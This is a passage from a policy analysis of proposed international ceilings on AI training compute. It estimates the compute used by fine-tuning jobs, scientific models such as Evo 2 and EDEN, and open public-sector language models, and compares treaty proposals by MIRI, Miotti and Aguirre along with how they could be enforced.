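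Cursor gives no total, but the split allows a rough estimate. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens, using 32 billion parameters per token. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was 7.5% of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which Cursor added 3.4 × 10²⁵. This assumes that Cursor's percentages refer to FLOP. If they refer to chip time or money, the true number is probably lower, because reinforcement learning performs fewer operations per chip-hour. Even at a third of the estimate, Cursor's additions would slightly exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

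| Adaptation job | Approximate FLOP | Times smaller than Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 10¹⁹ | 50 million |
| Phi-4-reasoning, reinforcement learning | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 12 million |
| Full fine-tuning, 70 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 million |
| Indic model, all stages | 7.6 × 10²² | 6,600 |
| Thomson, larger model | 7 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²³ | 1,800 to 7,000 |
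| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, reinforcement learning | 1 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²³ | 3,300 to 5,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 6 × 10²³ | 800 |
| Composer 2.5, all of Cursor's training | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 15 |

The large gap in the table between DeepSeek-R1 and Composer 2.5 may only reflect who publishes figures. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts R1 and V3 as a single model, because post-trained variants are numerous and hard to track. A facility would find much better public data on base models than on the jobs it would mostly review.

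### Does fine-tuning take less than 1% of pretraining compute?

The common claim that fine-tuning takes far less compute than frontier training used to be a fair summary. Epoch AI says that until recently developers typically used 100 times more compute on pretraining than on everything that followed. The claim still holds for small jobs and for the reinforcement learning of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which took about 0.4% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta had used to train the original model.

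Post-training can take up a larger share of a project's GPU-hours than of its FLOP. EngGPT2's post-training took 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.6% of the model's total, but it used about 4,000 of the project's 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6%. The chips ran at 21% of their peak speed during pretraining and well below 10% during post-training, when much of their time went to generating text and sitting idle while waiting for other chips.

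The claim is wrong for the larger reasoning models. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used 20% as much compute as its pretraining, and Cursor used more than five times as much compute on Composer 2.5 as Moonshot had used on the base model.

Even where the claim is true, it doesn't help much in choosing a ceiling, because a ceiling is a fixed number of operations and 1% of a very large run is still large. One percent of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone allowed to use that much could pretrain DeepSeek-V3 and have enough left over to repeat R1's reinforcement learning three times. A facility that wanted to admit all post-training, including the leading companies' own, would need a ceiling high enough to admit some frontier models too.

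### Why post-training has grown

Post-training used to take little compute because it relied on examples and ratings from people, which are expensive to collect, and extra passes over the same data soon stopped helping. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changed this around September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI judges that tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It also took far less additional compute, since post-training started at about a hundredth the size of pretraining.

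Developers quickly increased the compute they used for the reasoning stage of training. OpenAI said it trained o3, released four months after o1, with ten times as much compute as o1, almost certainly referring to this stage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and then billions. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) found that the leading companies were still concentrating on reinforcement learning a year later. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that AI improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training.

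Grok 4 is the clearest case at the frontier. A slide in xAI's launch presentation suggested that the company had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but the slide was ambiguous and probably referred to chip time. Converting chip time to FLOP requires utilisation rates. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, although their appendix uses 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. With equal chip time and utilisation of 25% for pretraining and 12.5% for reinforcement learning, the midpoints of the first two ranges, reinforcement learning would account for a third of Grok 4's operations. That would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or eight times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

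Such growth cannot last, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, a developer can expand it only as fast as the budget itself. In 2025 Epoch AI expected developers to reach that point within about a year if the tenfold jumps continued. Developers may also run short of suitable problems, and nobody knows how well reinforcement learning works in fields where a program cannot check the answer.

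Ord is more pessimistic about scaling reinforcement learning in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Using OpenAI's published results, he calculates that a developer must typically increase reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold to match the improvement from using 100 times more inference compute. He thinks the early increases were practical only because they started from so little compute, and that further increases will soon be impractical. If he is right, future gains will come mainly from inference, which a training ceiling doesn't limit. But he gives no reason to expect developers to cut their reinforcement learning back to 1%.

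The compute gap between adaptation and frontier training has narrowed because the largest adaptation jobs have grown faster than frontier runs. Growth in frontier runs has so far partly offset this narrowing. An international halt would remove that offset, because the largest frontier run would stop growing while adaptation jobs could keep growing up to the agreement's ceiling.

### Starting from a strong base model

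A ceiling on a training run limits how much compute a team adds, but the team's results also depend on how much compute someone else has already used to train the base model. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a team that trains from scratch gets a model trained with at most 10²⁴ FLOP. A team that starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, gets a model trained with a total of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40 times the ceiling.

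The added compute can also improve performance by far more than its share of the total. In Epoch AI's illustration, based on approximate costs for GPT-4.5, OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with older methods. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same overall performance. If $6 million buys about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3, then $2 million buys about 10²⁴ FLOP, and post-training of that size could lift a 10²⁵ FLOP base model to the level of a 10²⁶ FLOP model that had only the older kind of post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

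Fine-tuning can take far less compute than pretraining partly because pretraining has already supplied most of the knowledge. A model trained on millions of mathematics and programming texts contains much of what it needs to solve a hard problem, but it may answer too quickly or fail to check its work. Reinforcement learning can change that behavior with far less compute than it took to learn the material.

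A better base model also makes the same reinforcement learning more productive. Cursor tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, by giving three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, fine-tuning each on the same small dataset, and then running identical reinforcement learning on them. The copies that were better at predicting code after fine-tuning also earned higher rewards at the end. A facility that approved the same job for two applicants could therefore produce models of quite different strength, depending on the base model each applicant brought.

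Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. Many argue that it mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally, so the base model limits what any later run can achieve. If so, the model's average score should rise, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts should barely change. Cursor found that both measures improved throughout its training of Composer 2, so the model was solving problems it had previously failed to solve in repeated attempts. This is good evidence that a very large run can extend a model's abilities, but weaker evidence about a run of 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP, because Cursor was probably working at a much larger scale.

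The results were strong. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software faults in several programming languages, against 80.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two of the leading models at the time. On Terminal-Bench it scored 69.3%, well behind GPT-5.5's 82.7%. The independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer 2, which started from the same Kimi K2.5 model, had scored 73.7% and 61.7% on the two tests, so the improvement came entirely from Cursor's additional training.

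However, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 only to write software, and its scores are not evidence that it matches Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 in medicine or law. A modest training run on a strong base model is most likely to produce a model that is excellent in one field, particularly a field where programs can check the answers. Most scientific users of a shared facility would want such a model, but it is less reassuring in a field where a specialized model could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems.

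A per-run ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have blocked Cursor's work if the company had done it in a single run. It would have allowed DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's reinforcement learning runs, each of which turned an existing base model into one comparable to o1.

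## How much compute do scientific models need?

Most scientific models need far less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many would fall below the 10²² FLOP threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to require approval. The exceptions are a few large biology models. Evo 2, ESM3 and EDEN each used between 1 × 10²⁴ and 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a facility with a per-run ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could not have trained any of them.

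Biology is the best-documented field. Epoch AI has collected 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, mostly by universities. The majority have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Only a small subset have compute figures, which range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The rest are probably nearer the bottom of that range, because someone who trains a small model on a departmental server has little reason to count operations. About one in five is a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, and 58 of those start from ESM-2, a family of protein models that anyone can download.

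### Compute by field

Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot's base model learns from text. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that training ESM2-150M, a small member of the ESM-2 family, took about 10²¹ FLOP, and gives 6 × 10²¹ for the older ProtBERT. Newer models are larger. In 2026 the research organisation Biohub released the ESMC family in three sizes. According to Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf*, the smallest took 1.26 × 10²² FLOP, the middle one 2.17 × 10²² and the largest, with 6 billion parameters, 2.37 × 10²³.

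Models that predict a protein's three-dimensional structure have usually needed less compute than protein language models. DeepMind reported training AlphaFold 2 for about eleven days on 128 of Google's TPU v3 cores, which is roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI finds that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised protein models. The distinction is becoming less clear, though, because Biohub built its new structure predictor, ESMFold2, on top of the largest ESMC language model. A team repeating that work from scratch would need the compute for both.

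Compute varies more among genomic models, which learn from DNA, than among models in any other scientific field here. *dnaHNet* (2026) trained each of its models on four A100- or H100-class chips. Four H100s running for a month at 40% utilisation would perform only 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/550 of what Evo 2 used.

Fewer compute figures are published for weather models. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a global forecasting model from 2023, for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips. That is about 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and at most 2.1 × 10²² FLOP at peak speed. Newer models with finer detail can need several times more.

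Dataset size gives a rough estimate of how much compute chemistry and materials models need. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists OMol25, one of the largest datasets in these fields, as holding more than 100 million simulated structures of up to 350 atoms each, or at most about 35 billion atoms. If a model with 1 billion parameters treated each atom as a token, one pass through the data would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a hundred passes would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Real models also calculate the forces between neighbouring atoms, which could raise the compute tenfold or more, but most of the structures have fewer than 350 atoms, which would lower it.

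The only firm compute figures for medical imaging come from models trained on brain scans. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) puts BrainLM-111M, which learns from recordings of brain activity, at 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in six days. For several of the study's other estimates, the researchers measured the operations needed for a single training example and multiplied by the number of examples. This method would suit a shared facility because it doesn't depend on the rule of six. The researchers rightly declined to estimate compute from parameter counts alone, since BrainLM-111M has nine times as many parameters as its smaller version but used 250 times as much compute.

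| Model | Field | Approximate FLOP | Treatment under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM-13M | Brain scans | 8 × 10¹⁷ | No permission needed |
| BrainLM-111M | Brain scans | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | No permission needed |
| ESM2-150M | Protein sequences | 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structure | 3 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| GraphCast | Weather | 8.5 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
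| Evo 1 | Genomics | 1.3 × 10²² | Approval |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | Genomics | 9.4 × 10²² | Approval |
| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | Protein sequences | 2.4 × 10²³ | Approval |
| xTrimoPGLM | Protein sequences | 6 × 10²³ | Approval |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| EDEN, 28 billion parameters | Genomics | 1.95 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Genomics | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

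### Evo 2 and the other models above 10²⁴

Evo 2 is the hardest case for a low ceiling, because it is openly published, widely used and plainly scientific. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, built it with NVIDIA and several universities. Its larger version has 40.3 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA bases, each of which counts as one token:

6 × (40.3 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

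Brixi, Durrant and colleagues give the same figure in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The true count is somewhat higher because theirs leaves out the extra computation that long sequences require, and late in training the model processed sequences of up to a million bases. They ran part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which wouldn't reduce the total under MIRI's definition.

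Training Evo 2 at 40% utilisation would take 1.6 million H100-hours, or about twelve days on all of Isambard-AI. That is a little more than the UK's largest open-access award and well within EuroHPC's largest class.

The protein model ESM3 is a borderline case. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* puts its training compute at over 10²⁴ FLOP, and Brixi and colleagues list it at 1.07 × 10²⁴, which exceeds MIRI's limit by about as much as two careful estimates of the same run can differ. They also list 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, for which the rule of six gives only 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The simplest explanation is that ESM3 went through its data more than twice. A facility that calculated compute from the size of the dataset would have approved the job, which would then have exceeded the ceiling. Applicants therefore have to state on the form how many tokens the model will process, including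 repeats.

xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters, shows the opposite problem. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts it at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, on 768 A100s between 18 January and 30 June 2023. If all the chips worked throughout, they ran at about 18% of peak speed. An operator who charged the project for peak speed would have recorded 3.4 × 10²⁴ and stopped it less than a third of the way through.

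The newest of the large models is EDEN, from the British company Basecamp Research. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 28 billion parameters trained on 9.7 trillion tokens of DNA, which comes to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company reports 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 1,008 H100-generation chips. GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute, although Basecamp Research calls EDEN's training comparable in scale to that of GPT-4-class models.

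Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, Evo 2's developers could have trained a model with about 18 billion parameters, instead of 40 billion, on the same data. They also released a 7-billion-parameter version that used 24 times less compute than the large one, and comparing the two gives some idea of what scale added. Brixi and colleagues found the large model more sensitive to deletions in certain small RNA genes and better at predicting how quickly messenger RNA decays. Both versions completed genes more accurately than Evo 1. The gains from scale look worthwhile but modest, although nobody has trained the 18-billion-parameter model to check how much the ceiling would have reduced them.

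Users seem to value the extra size. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports over six million requests to the large version through one popular service and over two million to the small one. Most of the work it describes needed no new pretraining. Researchers used Evo 2 to score genetic variants linked to Alzheimer's disease and to classify mutations in farm animals. A halt on large training runs wouldn't affect these uses, since anyone can download the model, but it would affect any planned replacement for Evo 2.

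Raising the ceiling to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would admit Evo 2, the largest known biology model. With a small allowance for measurement error, it would also admit DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose language model behind R1, which stood near the frontier at the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.28 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 50% more than Evo 2, so compute alone cannot separate the two.

An operator also can't tell from the training software whether a job is for genomics. Evo 2 reads its data one byte at a time, and ordinary text is also stored as bytes, so an applicant could run much the same program on English instead of DNA. An operator who exempted genomics from the ceiling would have to inspect the data and keep inspecting it while the job ran.

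### Smaller models that beat larger ones

There is some evidence that science doesn't need such models, which would make refusing them matter less. Stanford HAI reports that MSAPairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leaders on a benchmark called ProteinGym. GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, beat one with 40 billion, which is almost certainly Evo 2. The gap in compute is almost certainly wide too, because by the rule of six, a model of GPN-Star's size would have to process more than 800 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, about 90 times as many as Evo 2 did.

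The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) cites a benchmarking study that found general-purpose DNA models worse than specialised ones at predicting gene expression and identifying the mutations that change it. Fine-tuning might close the gap, but it would also take little compute.

These benchmarks mostly test prediction. ProteinGym compares a model's predictions of which mutations improve or damage a protein with laboratory measurements. It doesn't test whether a model can write a long DNA sequence that works in a living cell, which is much of the reason for building Evo 2 and EDEN. After fine-tuning on thousands of related genomes, Evo 2 designed 285 complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them produced working viruses. Half of the gene-inserting enzymes that EDEN designed were active in human cells. Whether such designs require 10²⁴ FLOP is unknown,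 because nobody has published a fair comparison with a much smaller model given the same data and fine-tuning. But a small model's win on a prediction test is weak evidence that it could replace a large one in design.

The small models also use extra information that the benchmark scores don't reflect. MSAPairformer and GPN-Star work from alignments, which line up related sequences from many organisms to show which parts evolution has preserved, while Evo 2 works from a single sequence. Building the alignments requires searching large databases, and a count of training FLOP omits that work. For some molecules, no useful alignment exists. Latent Space's *ESM*, an introduction to an interview with Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, gives antibodies as the main example and notes that AlphaFold tends to do poorly on them.

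Rives and his colleagues have long argued that protein models keep improving with more data and compute. ESMFold2 supports them, since it relies on a plain language model yet beats AlphaFold 3 on some of the hardest protein problems. Epoch AI, however, thinks the amount and quality of biological data limit the field more than compute does. This disagreement matters less than it seems for choosing a ceiling, because even the best recent evidence for scaling comes from a run that a ceiling of 10²⁴ would allow. ESMC, the language model ESMFold2 relies on, used less than a quarter of ESM3's compute.

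The largest runs have also stopped growing, at least for now. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes rapid growth in the compute behind biology models from 2017 to 2021 and a slowdown afterwards. For the largest protein and DNA language models, Epoch AI puts the more recent growth rate at 3.7-fold a year, with an interval from 2 to 6. If that rate had continued after Evo 2's release in February 2025, a model released in January 2026 would have used about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. EDEN, which Basecamp announced that month, used less than Evo 2. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, and *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, a companion paper on EDEN, finds that one standard design still scales well. If growth resumed at 3.7-fold a year, the largest biology runs would pass 10²⁵ FLOP a little over a year later.

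### Open language models from public institutions

Some research needs a general-purpose language model. Universities, governments and nonprofits have trained several and published the data and code along with the parameters, which commercial developers rarely do. Researchers can then trace a model's answer back to a document it learned from, check whether a test question was in the training data, or repeat the training with one thing changed.

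Modest training runs can support much of this work. The nonprofit EleutherAI built the Pythia series for studying how models learn. In the comparison by Brixi and colleagues, the largest Pythia model took 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. OLMo 2 13B, from the Allen Institute for AI, took 4.4 × 10²³. MIRI's draft would allow both with approval.

Their successors are larger. The biggest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, which puts it just over 10²⁴ FLOP. Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives:

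6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is nearly three times Evo 2's compute and about twice DeepSeek-V3's. Falcon 180B, from a research institute funded by the Abu Dhabi government, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

These projects are harder to accommodate than Evo 2. An operator who inspected Evo 2's training data would find only DNA, and could reasonably conclude that the model would never write software or plan an attack. Apertus was trained on web pages, computer code and mathematics, as frontier models are. It was well behind the leading models at release, but that was due to its developers' methods and priorities as much as their compute, since DeepSeek had already done much better with half as much compute. A facility that approved 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a Swiss university would be trusting the university not to use DeepSeek's methods, most of which are public.

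Public ownership doesn't reduce the danger either, because nobody can recall parameters that an open project has published. Anyone who accepts MIRI's reasons for a ceiling should therefore apply it to Apertus as strictly as to a company's model. That would disadvantage countries that want a language model whose contents they can account for. They could adapt an existing open-weight model with under 10²³ FLOP, as the Indic project did, but most such models come with little information about their original training data, and fine-tuning cannot supply it.

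### A lower line for biological sequences

Giving biology models a higher compute ceiling would run counter to an earlier US policy. The 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The concern was that a model able to design useful proteins or genomes might also help someone design a pathogen or toxin, even if it was much smaller than a frontier language model.

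When Epoch AI examined the rule in early 2024, xTrimoPGLM was already at six times the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it. ESM3 later reached eleven times the threshold. Evo 2 appeared a month after the order was revoked and so never had to comply, but its large version would have been at 22 times the threshold. The smaller version's status would have depended on whether its rounded or actual parameter count was used. Arc calls it a 7-billion-parameter model, which with 2.4 trillion tokens gives 1.01 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold, but it actually has 6.5 billion parameters, which gives 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, just under it.

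The word "primarily" left a gap for general-purpose models trained on large amounts of biological data. A general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is typically trained on around ten trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI, its developer could include every known protein sequence, about 7 billion in total, and the dataset would still be mostly text. Such a model would not have triggered either threshold, while possibly matching the smaller biological models that had to report. A facility could close this gap by asking how many biological tokens a job will process, rather than what share of the data they make up.

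The evidence that a low compute ceiling would do little harm to science also suggests that it would do little for biosecurity. If a model with 200 million parameters can beat Evo 2 at judging mutations, then good biological prediction doesn't require large runs, whether the purpose is medical or harmful. Epoch AI suspects that compute is an even worse guide to misuse than to biological capability in general.

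As a safeguard, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. When they tried to make the model produce proteins from human viruses, its output was close to random. They warn that further training could undo this protection. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of the biology models that are not frontier language models.

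Further training takes very little compute. The virus that Evo 2 was trained to redesign has a genome of about 5,400 bases. One pass through 10,000 genomes of that length would take the 40-billion-parameter version 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/170,000 of the compute used for its original training. MIRI's draft would require approval for every ESMC model because its threshold is 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the old American threshold for biology. A fine-tuning job of 10¹⁹ FLOP would need no approval under either rule, so facility operators concerned about pathogens would have to screen biological data in jobs of every size.

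## Where have laws and treaty proposals drawn the line?

Treaty proposals would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. No law bans training at any size, but the European Union and California impose duties on developers whose models are trained with more than 10²³, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers who meet those duties may train models as large as they like.

### The three numbers in MIRI's draft

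The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for training above 10²², and bans post-training above 10²³. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, repeats all three numbers.

Approval would require written agreement from one American and one Chinese inspector, both on site. The applicant could use only training methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical staff could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities worried them. The developers of the Indic model, who used about 7.6 × 10²² FLOP to teach an existing model Indian languages, would have needed consent from both the United States and China.

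The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP because Scher and colleagues do not expect a model trained with that much compute using mid-2025 methods to be dangerous, and because they want some margin for better methods. Their reference point is DeepSeek-V3, which they put at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. They call their limit slightly below DeepSeek-V3, although it is only a third of that model's compute. Grok 4, at the frontier, used about 500 times as much compute as the limit. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

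Nobody can calculate the right ceiling, which is why MIRI calls its choice a gamble. Scaling laws forecast a model's text-prediction error, but researchers have no reliable way to infer from that error whether the model will have an ability such as doing AI research. The laws also assume that methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. Some AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices build biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake.

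That is a good argument for a low limit, but it would support 10²³ or 3 × 10²⁴ just as well. The 10²⁴ figure seems to come from DeepSeek-V3, since it is the first power of ten below that model's training compute. DeepSeek-V3 caused no catastrophe, so the same evidence could justify a limit just under 3 × 10²⁴.

Limits below the existing maximum have precedents. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Their own draft is less strict in this respect, because it would let people keep using models that exceed the limit.

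The draft sets a separate limit on post-training because of those existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. No agreement could stop people from using these, but inspectors could stop large modifications, which take many chips. The draft treats all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so an applicant couldn't avoid the lower limit by calling the job continued pretraining.

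The 10²³ limit would block important work that a general ceiling of 10²⁴ allows. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 used six times the 10²³ limit, and that for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra was at the limit or just over it.

The draft is less clear about new models. Its definition of post-training covers everything after pretraining, but the accompanying notes say the post-training limit is meant for models that predate the agreement. The narrower reading in the notes makes more sense. Under the definition, a team that pretrained a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP could not add 2 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning, even though it could have used 7 × 10²³ FLOP on pretraining alone.

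The approval threshold of 10²² FLOP is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Reviewing everything above it would also let the coalition's staff see whether models of a given size were becoming more capable despite the ban on research into better methods. Nobody would check the methods used below 10²² FLOP. MIRI accepts that this is another gamble, because it relies on even secretly improved methods being unable to produce superintelligence with so little compute.

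### Other proposals

In 2023, Miotti proposed a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would also have to regulate AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP through measures such as outside audits and risk assessments. The lower threshold would cover AlphaFold 2 and the weather model GraphCast, neither of which would need permission under MIRI's draft.

Miotti's ban is also much wider than MIRI's, because states would have to prohibit possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the permitted compute, so its users would have lost access to it.

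The treaty's definition of FLOP counts only 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train in 16-bit arithmetic. Under a literal reading, a 16-bit run of any size would count as zero. If states converted by bit length instead, a 16-bit run could reach 2 × 10²⁴ operations before the ban applied.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sets his ban a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, chose a figure above the training compute of any model at the time and accepts that the right one may be higher or lower. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP. He also proposes a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on running a model, equal to about 100,000 H100s at peak, which would restrict inference as well as training. In a scenario in an appendix on the Keep the Future Human website, the ban begins with the US government asking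 every company that does business in the country or uses American-made chips to stop any new run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and pressing other countries to do the same.

Grok 4 came out four months after the essay and used about half the compute allowed by the essay's 10²⁷ limit. On the earlier growth trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about five times that limit. A shared facility with this ceiling could still train another Grok 4, so the ceiling can't separate fine-tuning from frontier training.

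*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and finds numerical limits in four. The other four concentrate on verification and don't set a number. The paper's table lists Miotti's limit as 10²⁷ FLOP because it uses a later plan, *A Narrow Path* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, so he has proposed limits at both ends of the range. The later plan would also require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a briefing from ControlAI, the campaign group he runs, repeats that figure. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as sending all frontier development through a single international body, so its upper limit may mark the training reserved for that body.

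The table also overstates what some of the thresholds trigger. It lists Aguirre's 10²⁵ as a licensing threshold, but in his essay that figure triggers reporting, and licences depend on a model's capabilities. More importantly, the table attributes a ban at 10²⁵ to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). That paper does propose chips that stop a training run once it reaches a set number of operations, but it leaves the actual limit to a governing body. It mentions 10²⁵ as an example of the figures regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing it would bring "higher scrutiny" rather than a ban. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the table may record what the group had in mind.

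| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Lighter rules above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ (regulation) |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² (approval) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵, as an example | No figure |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (reporting) |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) |

### Why the bans are a thousandfold apart

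The proposals have different goals. Aguirre wants his ban to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit probably wouldn't prevent human-level general AI unless the limit were quite low. He would control such systems through licences and strict liability, under which developers pay for any harm whether or not they were at fault.

MIRI also wants to prevent superintelligence, but it worries about less capable models too, especially any that could do AI research on their own. If such a model spread widely, inspectors would find it much harder to enforce a ban on that research. MIRI adds that someone mainly concerned about job losses might want a limit low enough to stop any model better than today's. Miotti's 2023 treaty prohibits human-level AI, however little compute it takes.

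The two proposals also differ in what they would allow while no one knows where the danger starts. Under Aguirre's limit, developers could keep building larger models until regulators found a reason to lower it. Under MIRI's, developers would have to stop well short of today's frontier until someone showed that a higher limit was safe. Which seems more reasonable probably depends on how much a person trusts regulators to act in time.

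Higher ceilings are easier to enforce. Aguirre wants rules that affect only a few large companies. MIRI gives low priority to ease of monitoring, although it acknowledges that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a data centre can be before inspectors can no longer find it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. The table shows how long hidden sites of these sizes would take to reach each limit at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

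| Size of hidden site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100-equivalents | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |

Inspectors could enforce a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP largely by watching big sites. A developer could break a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a year with a single container of chips, so the proposal by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring nearly every AI chip. This would be difficult, because around a million of the world's 20 million AI chips have no traceable owner, according to an estimate by Koopmanschap and Barten.

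The cut-off of 10,000 chips is uncertain. It rests mainly on one test, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a government trying to hide a site might conceal one with more than 10,000 chips.

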